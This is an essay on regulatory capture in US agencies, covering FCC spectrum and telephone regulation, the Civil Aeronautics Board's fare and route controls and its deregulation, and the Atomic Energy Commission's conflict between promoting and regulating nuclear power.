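In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the whole system rested on a mistake. Judges and legislators had reasoned that the government had to choose who got frequencies because there were too few for everyone. Coase replied that nearly everything in an economy is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same land at once, and the usual solution is to let someone own the land and sell it. He argued that the government could do the same with frequencies. In a passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he listed police, taxis, oil prospectors and film companies among the possible users, and thought such variety made prices especially useful.

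Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed selling frequencies in 1951, before Coase did. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission, dismissed the idea as an amusement for economists. Coase found Smythe's reply so weak that it convinced him Herzel was right.

Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but rejects his history. In 1926 an Illinois court ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which had used the frequency first. Congress therefore had a working example of property rights when it passed a resolution that December denying that anyone could own a frequency.

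*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) describes the 1927 act as a bargain. Established broadcasters got free licenses and protection from newcomers, who could otherwise have claimed unused frequencies. Politicians got influence over programs. The First Amendment stopped them from giving direct orders, but stations had to renew their licenses regularly, so they would yield to informal pressure.

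Hazlett has some good evidence for this. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote much of the act, recalled that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public-interest standard. Another economist, Harvey Levin, later estimated that about 80 percent of the profits of stations on the main television band came from holding a scarce license. But Levin's figure shows only who profited decades later, so it is weak evidence of what Congress wanted in 1927.

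Moss and Fein (2003) reviewed the hearings and debates in *Radio Regulation Revisited* and found that legislators worried above all about a few companies controlling political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another one, but if it bought the powerful radio stations, there would be no frequencies left for a rival. The act also barred foreigners from holding licenses, which fits poorly with Hazlett's theory because it reduced the number of people who could buy an established broadcaster's station.

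Moss and Fein compare frequencies to votes. A market in votes would give them to the people who valued them most, but it would still be intolerable. The comparison explains why legislators resisted an unrestricted market in frequencies, but not why they gave frequencies away, since Congress could have sold them and limited how many each company could own. Moss and Fein also concede that regulators favored commercial stations from the start and ended up with three bland networks.

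In the Communications Act of 1934, Congress re-enacted the Radio Act of 1927 in full. By then it had seen seven years of results, so Hazlett infers in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (2014) that it had got what it wanted. The vote against reserving channels for nonprofit stations supports the same inference. But broadcasters were far richer and better organized in 1934 than in 1927, so this is better evidence of what Congress wanted in 1934 than of what it wanted in 1927.

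I think both motives were present and that Coase's "mistake" is the least convincing of the three explanations. His policy proposal has fared much better than his account of the history. The government gave out licenses through hearings until the 1980s, then gave out most cellular telephone licenses by lottery, which attracted nearly 400,000 applications. Congress allowed auctions in 1993, though not at first for radio and television stations, and winning bids had passed $20 billion by April 1996.

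### Broadcasting under the new commission

The 1934 act replaced the Federal Radio Commission with the Federal Communications Commission, which also regulated telephones and telegraphs. In 1941 the new commission set rules for the radio networks. NBC, CBS and a smaller rival, Mutual, had contracts with more than half of the country's commercial stations. Exclusive contracts stopped many stations from carrying another network's programs, so many listeners missed the 1939 World Series, to which Mutual had bought the rights. The commission banned such contracts and forbade any company to run two networks. NBC and CBS sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. NBC had to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC. The commission's rules are evidence against the idea that the networks controlled it.

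Its treatment of FM radio looks worse. Edwin Armstrong had invented FM, which sounded much better than AM, and in 1940 he persuaded the commission to give it its own band. In 1945 the commission moved FM to higher frequencies, which made every existing FM transmitter and receiver obsolete. NBC and CBS had asked for the move, arguing that the upper atmosphere would cause interference in the old band. According to the Hoover Institution review, nearly all the experts disagreed.

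Hazlett overstated the case when he said that this "nonsense theory" killed FM for 20 years, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's account of a panel discussion, *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026). Signals in the old band do sometimes travel much too far, and FM also suffered because the public was buying televisions and many owners played the same programs on their AM and FM stations. In the 1960s the commission made owners in larger cities offer separate FM programs, and by 1979 FM had more listeners than AM.

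In September 1948 the commission stopped granting permits for new television stations because it had been placing them too close together. It expected to resume within months but did not do so until April 1952. Only stations that already had permits could open in the meantime, so about a hundred broadcasters faced little local competition while the networks signed them up as affiliates.

The 1952 plan that ended the freeze mixed the 12 existing channels with 70 new ones at much higher frequencies, and most television sets could not receive the new channels. Few cities had more than three of the older channels, and DuMont, the fourth network, closed within a few years. Congress did not require new sets to receive all the channels until 1962. But the plan reserved channels for 242 educational stations, and Congress had refused to reserve any for education in radio.

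A television license was by now worth a fortune, and the commission gave it free to the applicant it thought would best serve the public. In 1958 a House subcommittee found that Commissioner Richard Mack had taken money from a lawyer who was helping an applicant for a Miami channel. Mack had voted for that applicant, and he resigned that March. John Doerfer, the chairman, resigned two years later after accepting a trip on a broadcaster's yacht. In the Miami case, one company bought an advantage over its rivals, which is corruption but not quite the same as an industry controlling its regulator.

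Cable television is the better case for capture. Cable began in 1948 as a way to bring broadcasts to towns with poor reception. In the 1960s cable companies began to bring distant stations into places that already had local ones, and broadcasters asked the commission for protection. The commission responded with rules that largely kept cable from competing in the 100 biggest markets. It argued that cable would take viewers from weak local stations, which people without cable depended on. The worry was reasonable, but the commission kept restrictions for years without good evidence of such harm. In 1977 a court struck down the commission's limits on pay channels. The commission's own economists then found that cable did little damage to local stations, and in 1980 the commission repealed most of the remaining limits on importing distant stations.

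### The telephone monopoly

The Interstate Commerce Commission had authority over telephones from 1910 but gave nearly all its attention to railroads. It standardized telephone companies' accounts, heard few complaints about rates, and in the 1920s approved almost all of AT&T's proposed purchases of independent telephone companies. AT&T's local companies served most of the country's telephones, though thousands of independent companies remained. AT&T also owned the long-distance network and Western Electric, which made telephone equipment.

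The 1934 act directed the new commission to make service available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States." For three decades the commission settled most long-distance rates in private talks with AT&T, and it did not open its first full investigation of the rates until 1965.

The share of American households with a telephone rose from about 37 percent in 1940 to about 93 percent in 1980. Federal and state regulators helped by having long-distance callers pay part of the cost of local networks, which kept local bills low. Rising incomes and federal loans to rural telephone companies probably helped too, so the Federal Communications Commission deserves only part of the credit for what was still a considerable achievement. The subsidy also gave regulators a reason to protect AT&T from competitors who might take its profitable long-distance calls.

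AT&T also forbade customers to attach anything to its telephones unless AT&T had supplied it. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. Its maker complained to the commission in 1948, and in 1955 the commission sided with AT&T because the cup muffled the voice. The following year an appeals court reversed the decision, noting that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

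The commission later went further than the court had required. The Carterfone, invented by Thomas Carter, linked a two-way radio to a telephone handset. AT&T banned it too, but in 1968 the commission struck down the ban and opened the network to any device that did not harm it. AT&T then insisted that customers rent a protective connector for outside equipment. In the 1970s the commission replaced this requirement with technical standards, and any manufacturer could register a telephone, answering machine or modem that met them.

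Long-distance service opened to competition more slowly. In 1963 a small company called MCI asked to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis for business customers. The commission approved it in 1969 by four votes to three, and two years later let other companies build such links. When MCI began to sell ordinary long-distance calls, the commission ordered it to stop, but an appeals court overruled the commission in 1977. MCI also depended on AT&T's local companies to connect its calls, and AT&T had a strong incentive to make this slow and expensive.

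The Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1974. AT&T argued that regulation by the commission shielded it from such a suit, but the court disagreed. The two sides settled in January 1982. When Judge Harold Greene approved a modified settlement that August, he wrote that the commission had struggled, largely without success, to stop AT&T's anticompetitive practices. The commission could order AT&T to treat its rivals fairly, but it could rarely check whether AT&T did. The settlement removed much of the need to check by making AT&T give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms on January 1, 1984.

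## The Civil Aeronautics Board and the theory of capture, 1938 to 1985

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled the routes and fares of American airlines for about forty years. Economists came to treat it as the standard example of a regulator that served its industry, yet its own leaders helped persuade Congress to close it.

The early airlines relied on government money. From 1925 the Post Office hired private companies to fly the mail, and it could pay them more than it earned from the mail. According to Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation*, the Hoover administration's mail routes followed the main railroad lines, with United flying west through Chicago and TWA through St. Louis. Starting an airline was still fairly easy, so small companies kept appearing, and during the Depression not all the existing airlines could make a profit.

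The airlines asked Congress for protection. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) says they found a model in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which had just shielded established truckers from newcomers. A lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted the legislation, according to Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* Michael Levine is not neutral, since he had worked at the board as an attorney and wanted deregulation. But *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2008), which is much more cautious about deregulation, also describes the law as the industry's success.

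The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up a five-member board, renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, and gave it the duty of "promotion, encouragement and development of civil aeronautics." A 1934 law was meant to stop airlines from earning too much. The 1938 act let the board set minimum as well as maximum fares, and its members paid more attention to whether airlines were earning enough. Safety became the job of a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration.

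### Sixteen airlines and no more

An airline needed a certificate from the board for every route it flew between states, and had to show that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service. The 16 long-distance airlines already operating in 1938, known as trunk carriers, received certificates by right for their existing routes. Over the next forty years, the board admitted no new trunk carriers, although traffic grew by around 15 percent a year. Mergers reduced their number from 16 to 11.

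The board also protected the trunk carriers from each other. A carrier that wanted to fly another's route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there. Borenstein and Rose report that 23 of the 100 busiest city pairs effectively had a single airline in 1958, and another 57 had two. The board often gave lucrative new routes to airlines in financial trouble, or as a reward for serving unprofitable towns. After the Second World War it let in some smaller "local service" airlines, but it mostly kept them on short routes that fed passengers to the trunk carriers. They still had less than a tenth of domestic traffic in 1978.

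The board could also refuse an application by not hearing it. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly coast to coast for $79. The board gave the application a low priority, and under its rules it dismissed any application it had not heard within three years. World tried again later at $89, when the regular fare was about $175. Continental Airlines waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver. Kahn writes in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that in the early 1970s the board went almost six years without hearing any applications for route changes.

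In 1975 the board refused to let Federal Express, then a small cargo company, fly five larger aircraft. The company had to send several small jets at once on its busiest routes instead.

Airlines had to file every fare with the board, which could suspend it or set another. The board usually approved general increases and disallowed discounts, on the grounds that they hurt competitors or treated passengers unequally. It had no formal standard for a reasonable fare until the early 1970s, when it adopted a formula based on distance and the industry's average costs. The formula allowed a 12 percent return on investment and assumed that planes would fly 55 percent full.

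John Robson, who became chairman in 1975, recalled in the magazine Regulation (1998) that the board's staff often struggled to find a plausible rationale for an outcome the members had chosen because of precedent or politics. By his account, the board had plenty of expertise but often did not use it. The board also had to rule on whether employees of two affiliated airlines could wear similar uniforms.

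### Four theories of why regulators favor industry

By the 1970s there were several theories of why agencies behave this way. The political scientist Samuel Huntington based his on the Interstate Commerce Commission's need for political allies. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), whose title uses a medical term for a gradual wasting of the body, he argued that an agency stays healthy only while its supporters outweigh its opponents. Farmers and shippers had supported the commission at first, but after the First World War it turned to the railroads for support. By the time the railroads declined, it had alienated truckers, barge lines and other government departments. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93 percent of cases from 1936 to 1940, but in only 74 percent from 1946 to 1950. Huntington wanted to end its independence and divide its work among three bodies inside the Commerce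 Department.

His theory predicts that an agency that depends on one industry for support will weaken when that industry does. The board did depend on the airlines, but they were growing very fast, so the theory doesn't explain why the board closed.

Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, proposed that all such commissions go through a life cycle. Public anger at some abuse leads a legislature to create one. The young commission is eager but inexperienced, and the firms fight it. Then the public loses interest, so the commission gradually learns to get along with the firms. In old age it mainly protects them and resists change.

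The cycle only loosely fits the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was toughest in its third decade, and it fits the Civil Aeronautics Board even less well. The airlines had asked for the board to be created, and it protected them from the start, so it never had an early period of challenging them.

The economist George Stigler had an explanation for that. He and Claire Friedland had studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022). Stigler (1971) therefore treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and interest groups demand. He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 article. The phrase would have fit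 his argument poorly, because an industry doesn't need to capture an agency that Congress created to benefit it.

Stigler's theory depends on small groups organizing more readily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs ten million travelers $10 each per year and gives ten airlines $10 million each. No traveler will study aviation policy or organize a protest to save $10, but every airline will hire lobbyists. Stigler therefore predicts that industries will seek regulation and that regulators will keep newcomers out and prices up. This describes the board very well, and Stigler used its refusal of new airlines as an example, according to the Independent Institute's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*.

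Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, agreed with most of this but not with the idea that one group wins everything. Sam Peltzman imagined a regulator who wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as the price, p, goes up. Profit is itself a function of price, f(p). The regulator does best at the price where

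M_π × f_p = −M_p

Here M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, f_p is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and −M_p is the support that the higher price loses among consumers. As long as consumers object at all, −M_p is positive, so f_p must be too, and the industry could still make more money by charging more than the chosen price. A monopolist would raise the price until f_p reached zero. Peltzman's regulator stops before that, even if the industry is much stronger politically than its customers.

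By similar reasoning, the regulator will let some consumers share the gains and make some producers pay. Peltzman also expected regulators to favor producers in depressions and consumers in good times. The board fits this theory reasonably well. Congress created it in a depression to rescue producers, and it kept fares for short flights artificially low while passengers on long flights paid the difference. Peltzman's theory explains why the board favored different groups better than Stigler's does, though partly because it rules out fewer outcomes.

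### Fares in California and Texas

The most damaging evidence against the board came from airlines it did not control. Its powers covered travel between states, so an airline that flew only within California or Texas needed no certificate from it. In 1965 Levine pointed out that the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65, while Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter.

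A Senate inquiry later examined the same two routes using 1974 fares. Bailey gives the figures, and the fares per mile and the passengers per flight follow from them:

| | San Francisco–Los Angeles | Boston–Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Fare per mile | 5.5 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Passengers on the route | about 915,000 | about 981,000 |
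| Seats in a Boeing 727-200 | 158 (Pacific Southwest) | 121 (American) |
| Average share of seats filled | 60 percent | 55 percent |
| Passengers per flight | 95 | 67 |

The seating figures are each airline's averages for that aircraft. If they held on these routes, American could have collected the same money from 95 passengers by charging each about $29. Fewer seats and emptier planes therefore explain around $12 of the $23 difference. The extra distance explains about $3 if costs rise in proportion to miles, which leaves roughly $7 for everything else, such as less productive staff.

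The inquiry considered other explanations. Traffic on the two routes was similar, and the Federal Aviation Administration found no extra costs from bad weather in the East. The difference was typically $20 to $30, and the airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of it on most routes.

Fares on the same route make an even better comparison, because weather and traffic cannot explain the difference. Levine reported that in January 1976, passengers on the same plane between Los Angeles and San Francisco paid $22.50 if they bought their tickets in California and the board's fare of $44 if they bought them outside the state. In Texas, Southwest Airlines charged $25 to fly from Dallas to San Antonio during working hours and $15 at other times, while the board's fare was $37.

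California is a flawed example of a free market. According to *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*, the state's utilities commission already controlled fares, and in September 1965 it also gained power over entry, routes and service. The 1974 figures therefore compare a strict regulator with a milder one. Levine's 1965 figures predate that change and show much the same gap, so the state commission seems unlikely to have caused the low fares.

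The route between Los Angeles and San Francisco was also the busiest in the world at the time, and Pacific Southwest was a very simple business. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, notes that before 1965 the airline never served more than five airports at once, while the trunk carriers in 1972 each served between 37 and 89 cities. In 1965 it produced about 1.27 million seat-miles (one seat flown one mile) per employee, against 603,000 for the trunk carriers. Jordan blamed the board for much of this gap because its limits on entry forced a few airlines to do every kind of flying. But a national network would probably have cost more to run even without those limits.

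Another economist, Theodore Keeler, avoided part of this problem by estimating what each route should cost. His model predicted fares within California to within about 3 percent. On routes the board regulated, it implied that 1968 fares were between 20 and nearly 100 percent above cost, with generally larger markups on longer flights. In 1977 GAO, the congressional auditor, updated his work and estimated that travelers could have saved more than a billion dollars a year.

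### Why the airlines did not get rich

Despite such fares, the airlines were not very profitable. Kahn says that in the first half of the 1970s the trunk carriers earned an average of only 3 percent on their shareholders' money.

The board controlled fares, but the law barred it from stopping an airline from adding flights or buying better planes. Unable to compete on price, airlines competed on convenience and comfort. The higher the fare, the fewer passengers a flight needed to cover its costs. Levine estimated that a coast-to-coast flight at the board's fare broke even with 30 to 40 percent of its seats full. An airline could therefore afford to add a half-empty flight, and most of the passengers it gained came from rivals, which then added flights of their own. This continued until the typical plane carried few more passengers than it needed to break even.

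Efficient airlines offered more flights and more legroom, and weaker ones had to match them and lost money. The board then raised fares to help the weaker airlines, but the efficient ones used the extra money to add more flights, and the cycle could start again. By the early 1970s the average plane on regulated routes was less than half full, compared with over 71 percent full in California from 1960 to 1965. The airlines also put fewer seats in each plane. Levine calculated that with normal seating, the trunk carriers' planes would have been only 39 percent full in the year to August 1975, not 53 percent as they reported.

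Some of the money went to other groups. Aircraft makers sold more planes than the traffic required. Pilots' unions could win high wages without worrying that a cheaper airline would take the business, although later studies estimated the gain for airline workers at only 10 to 15 percent of wages. Lenders were safe because the board usually arranged mergers for failing airlines. Some passengers, particularly business travelers, liked frequent flights with an empty seat beside them.

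This is awkward for Stigler's theory. The airlines got the law they wanted, but it protected them only from newcomers and not from each other. A private cartel would have limited each member's flights. Peltzman did predict that a government cartel would pay its members less than a private one could, because of the need to appease consumers. But much of the airlines' money was paying for empty seats instead of going to consumers as lower prices.

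### How the board closed

By 1974 economists had been criticizing the board for more than a decade with little effect. Inflation and unemployment were high, the press was attacking the freeze on new routes, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a subject for his subcommittee. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor on leave to work for him and later a Supreme Court justice, suggested airlines. In early 1975 Kennedy held hearings on whether fares were too high, whether the board had blocked new airlines, and whether reform would hurt small towns. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the National Association of Manufacturers both came to support reform.

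Most airlines and their unions opposed deregulation. One airline head argued in the magazine Regulation (1977) that every society in history had needed to regulate its transportation. But United, the largest domestic airline, dissented because it was tired of losing route applications. Reason's *If You Can Afford a Plane Ticket, Thank Deregulation* says that this kept the trade association neutral, since the association took positions only when all its members agreed.

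Even so, Levine predicted in the spring of 1976 that deregulation would not happen. He wrote that only consumers stood to gain, and that they had learned to believe regulation protected them. In April of that year the board unanimously endorsed deregulation.

Robson, whom President Ford had appointed, also began approving discounts and more charter flights. In June 1976 he proposed deregulating air cargo completely, which went further than either Kennedy or Ford had proposed at the time. Cargo airlines wanted this, and passenger airlines were too busy with their own fight to object. Congress passed the proposal in 1977. Federal Express immediately began buying planes seven times the size of its old ones, and its shipments grew by 38 percent the next year.

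President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman in the summer of 1977 and appointed Bailey to the board. Levine joined the senior staff. Kahn had written the leading textbook on the economics of regulation. In *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World* (1979), he cited Stigler on how regulated monopoly tempts governments to redistribute income through prices.

Kahn's board began loosening its rules before Congress changed the law. It let airlines cut fares before allowing increases, so that travelers would see the benefits first. American introduced "Super Saver" tickets for people who booked early and stayed at least a week. The board also reversed the burden of proof on routes. At underused airports such as Newark, Baltimore and Chicago's Midway, it asked the existing airlines to explain why it should not let any airline fly there. Fares fell and planes filled up, which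 made it much easier for Congress to vote for a permanent change.

Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on October 24, 1978. The board's control over domestic routes was to end in December 1981 and its control over fares a year later. A sunset clause in the act set January 1, 1985, as the date for closing the board. Representative Elliott Levitas, an opponent of the bill, had added the clause as a poison pill, according to Reason, but Congress kept it without debate. The board closed on schedule, and the Transportation Department took over its international work and a subsidy program for flights to small towns, which Congress had created to win votes for the bill.

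### Results and critics

After inflation, the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before 1978 and by 2.2 percent a year between 1978 and 1988. Traffic grew faster in the earlier decade. Supporters of deregulation usually begin with the fall in fares after 1978, but Common Dreams' *Airline Deregulation* makes this comparison with the previous decade and concludes that the policy was a failure.

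To estimate what fares would have been if the board had survived, Borenstein and Rose used the board's fare formula, which the Transportation Department still updates. They found that actual fares in 2007 were 29 percent below the formula, a saving of about $30 billion that year, but noted that this estimate is fragile. The formula assumes that planes are 55 percent full, but by 2007 they were 80 percent full, which spreads the cost of a flight over more people. Correcting for this removes 84 percent of the saving. The board also allowed some discounts, and by one estimate actual fares in 1977 were already 15 percent below the formula. Correcting for the discounts alone removes about half of the saving, and making both corrections removes all of it.

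This is probably too harsh. The first correction assumes that the board would have filled the planes, but its rules were the main reason they were empty. The formula also takes the industry's productivity as given, although competition may have caused some of the improvement. So the saving was probably real but smaller than 29 percent, and passengers had to accept crowded cabins to get part of it. David Richards, a former board employee who made the estimate about discounts, goes further, arguing that fares have generally been higher than they would have been if regulation had continued.

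The gains were also uneven. About a quarter of economy passengers in 2007 paid more than they would have under the board's formula. Fares fell most on long routes, where the board had kept them furthest above cost. They stayed roughly 20 percent higher at "hub" airports, where one airline connects passengers between flights and often faces little competition. Few economists had expected hubs to become so important.

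Competition was hard on the airlines. By 1984, 47 new ones had joined the 23 that were flying jets before deregulation. Only two of the 47 were still operating in 2008, and five of the seven largest airlines at that time had been through bankruptcy at least once. The bankruptcies hurt shareholders and also workers, some of whom lost pay or pensions. Borenstein and Rose found little sign that passengers were hurt, because most bankrupt airlines kept flying and rivals quickly replaced much of the service those airlines cut.

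Concentration is harder to judge. The usual measure is the sum of the squares of each airline's share of a route, so a monopoly scores 1 and two equal competitors score 0.5. The average route's score fell from 0.61 in 1979 to 0.43 in 1986, then rose to about 0.52 by 2007. Regulators allowed many mergers in the 1980s because they believed the mere threat of a new competitor would hold fares down, but it did so only on some routes where that competitor was Southwest.

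More large mergers followed. Common Dreams complains that four airlines controlled 85 percent of the market by 2013, whereas ten had controlled 90 percent before deregulation. But travelers care about how many airlines fly their route, and under the board it was often one or two.

Many people had feared that small towns would lose their flights after deregulation. These towns had already been losing flights under the board, which let trunk carriers drop almost any city from the mid-1960s. A 1996 study by the congressional auditors found that departures from small airports had risen by 50 percent since 1978, compared with 68 percent at large ones. In a sample of 87 small and medium-sized markets, 65 had lower fares and better service. Some of these gains depended on the subsidies, which were supposed to end in the 1980s but have survived. The critics have a stronger case about medium-sized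 cities, because St. Louis, Pittsburgh, Cincinnati and Memphis have lost many of their flights in more recent years, and some cities now pay airlines to stay.

### An agency that argued for its own abolition

Bailey, who helped run the board in its last years, concedes that its earlier refusal to admit new airlines looks like capture. Much of the evidence would satisfy Carpenter and Moss, since the airlines openly sought protection and the board provided it for decades at travelers' expense. However, the board's statute required it to promote aviation and to admit new airlines only if the public needed them. Much of the capture took place in Congress in 1938, before the board had made any decisions.

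If the airlines had captured the board, it is hard to explain why they let Congress abolish it. Peltzman later suggested that they had less to defend, because competition for passengers had used up so much of their profit. United thought it could do better without the board. This explanation is plausible, but trucking is a serious problem for it, because regulated truckers did make high profits and Congress still freed entry into their business in 1980.

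McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* contrasts Peltzman's view with Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's. Derthick and Quirk accept that industries had captured their regulators, but they credit the end of capture to politicians who held public hearings, economists who supplied the analysis, and reformers who took over the agencies. Most people who give this account, including Robson and Bailey, are describing their own achievements, but the dates support them. The board froze new routes until the mid-1970s and endorsed deregulation in April 1976, within about a year of Robson's arrival as chairman. The airlines' finances had changed much more slowly than the board's leadership.

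Weingast (1978) offers a way to reconcile the two, with a model in which producers dominate an agency as long as ordinary voters ignore it. If the issue starts to win or lose votes, politicians have a reason to side with the public, and a captured agency can recover. Inflation turned the price of a plane ticket into that kind of issue, and the California fares gave Kennedy an example any voter could understand.

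Stigler's theory therefore explains why the board existed and whom it protected much better than it explains the board's end. Capture was also less permanent than Bernstein's picture of old age suggests, since two determined chairmen undid much of it in about three years. They could do this partly because the statute gave the board wide discretion, which earlier members had used to keep airlines out. Closing the board also made the change harder to reverse. Levine later observed, as Bailey reports, that an attempt to restore regulation would have had no agency to work through, and that the old and new airlines no longer wanted the same thing.

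## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, regulated its safety, and made the country's nuclear weapons. The Civil Aeronautics Board, in its later decades, promoted the airlines but left safety to a separate agency. The commission is probably the best-known American case of mission conflict, and many of its critics blamed that conflict when Congress abolished it in 1974.

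### From monopoly to licensing

Congress created the commission in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Controlling the Atom*, an official history (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), describes the long fight over the bill as largely a struggle over whether civilians or the military would control the new agency. The act gave control to five civilian commissioners, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. They decided policy by majority vote, and a general manager ran the staff.

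The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced it. No private company could own a reactor, so there was no nuclear power industry to regulate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run their own reactors under license. It required the commission to encourage the new industry and protect public health and safety, while continuing to make weapons. It did not specify how safe a reactor had to be.

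A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. The commission could grant the permit while some safety questions were still open, as long as it expected the company to answer them before the plant ran. This let companies start building designs that nobody had fully tested, but it left the commission to face some of the hardest questions after the company had spent most of the money for the plant.

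From 1955 the commission paid for some of the research on private reactors and waived charges for their fuel, so it was subsidizing plants that it would later license. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, worried that year that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Mazuzan and Walker describe the commission's constant effort to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to hold back the industry.

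### Money and staff

Regulation was by far the smallest of the commission's three jobs. In its report on the bill that abolished the commission, the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, gave these planned budgets for the 1975 fiscal year:

| Activity | Budget, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Weapons and other military work | 1,542 |
| Civilian energy, mostly nuclear | 1,453 |
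| Physical, biomedical and environmental research | 554 |
| General support for these programs | 230 |
| Regulation | 68 |

Regulation therefore got less than 2 percent of the total. The regulatory division had a much larger share of the commission's employees in 1974, about 1,400 of 7,439, but contractors did most of the commission's other work and employed about 85,000 more people. Companies and universities ran the bomb factories and laboratories that the commission owned (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). General Electric, one of the two leading makers of power reactors, also ran the commission's plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for years.

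The regulators' budget grew much faster than the industry, according to figures from the same Senate committee that called them "weak and undernourished." From 1969 to 1974, their budget rose from $9 million to $54 million, while the number of plants, including those that utilities had only ordered or announced, rose from 104 to 247. Spending per plant rose from about $87,000 to $219,000, nearly doubling after adjustment for inflation.

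The staff shortage had been worse in the 1960s. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while the staff grew by only half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

### A committee of enthusiasts

A single committee in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and every bill on atomic energy went through it. It was the only joint committee that could recommend legislation to both houses, and Congress generally approved what it recommended. The law also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed."

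This arrangement gave the committee unusual expertise and power over the commission, but most of its leading members strongly supported nuclear power. In the 1950s its Democrats complained that the commission was developing reactors too slowly, and some wanted the government to build its own. James Ramey, the committee's executive director from 1956, later served as a commissioner until 1973. Power Magazine describes him as very influential at the commission.

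The committee sometimes demanded more caution, or at least more openness. But its members had the same mission conflict as the agency they supervised, and other members of Congress had little chance to raise doubts.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. They named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes, and it used liquid sodium instead of water as its coolant. A much smaller breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment two months earlier.

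The commission's outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded in June that too little was known to be confident that the reactor could run safely at that site, and they wanted more experiments first. The commission did not publish their report, but Thomas Murray, a commissioner who opposed the permit, told Congress about it. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, then told a congressional hearing that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking, although the commission had not finished its review.

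The commission issued the permit in August. It reasoned that the company could do the missing research during construction, and that the commission could still refuse an operating license. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious about the secrecy. Several labor unions, including the auto workers, challenged the permit and won in an appeals court in 1960.

In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two, accepting the commission's view that a company did not have to prove a reactor safe before starting to build it. Justice William Douglas objected in his dissent that once a company had spent millions, momentum would favor the company. His objection was a good one against the whole licensing system, but the advisers' doubts also show why waiting for certainty might have meant never building a new kind of reactor.

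In October 1966, a piece of metal broke loose inside the Fermi reactor and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Two of its 103 fuel assemblies partly melted, but no radiation harmed the public. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organization favors nuclear power, say the accident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. They are probably right, but the commission had issued the permit ten years earlier without knowing how such an accident would turn out.

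The case is fairly strong evidence of mission conflict. The chairman's promise to attend the groundbreaking suggests that he had prejudged the review, and the commission kept its advisers' doubts from the public when it most wanted private companies to invest. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the commission was at least as eager for the project as the companies.

### A cap on damages

Manufacturers and utilities were reluctant to build reactors without protection from lawsuits after a major accident. Private insurers could offer about $60 million in coverage per plant, which was a large sum for them at the time but far less than a disaster might cost. The Joint Committee asked the commission to estimate how bad an accident could be, and the commission assigned the estimate to its Brookhaven laboratory.

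The result was WASH-740, a study published in March 1957. It described hypothetical accidents at a fairly small power reactor 30 miles from a city of a million people. In the worst case, half of the radioactive material in the core would escape, the weather would carry it toward the city, and the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The study estimated that no members of the public would die if the reactor's containment (the sealed structure around it) held.

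Experts who estimated the probability of a major release put it between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. Even if every major release were as deadly as the worst case, 100 reactors would kill an average of about three people a year at the highest estimate and about one person every 3,000 years at the lowest. Because the estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, nobody could use the study to say how safe reactors were.

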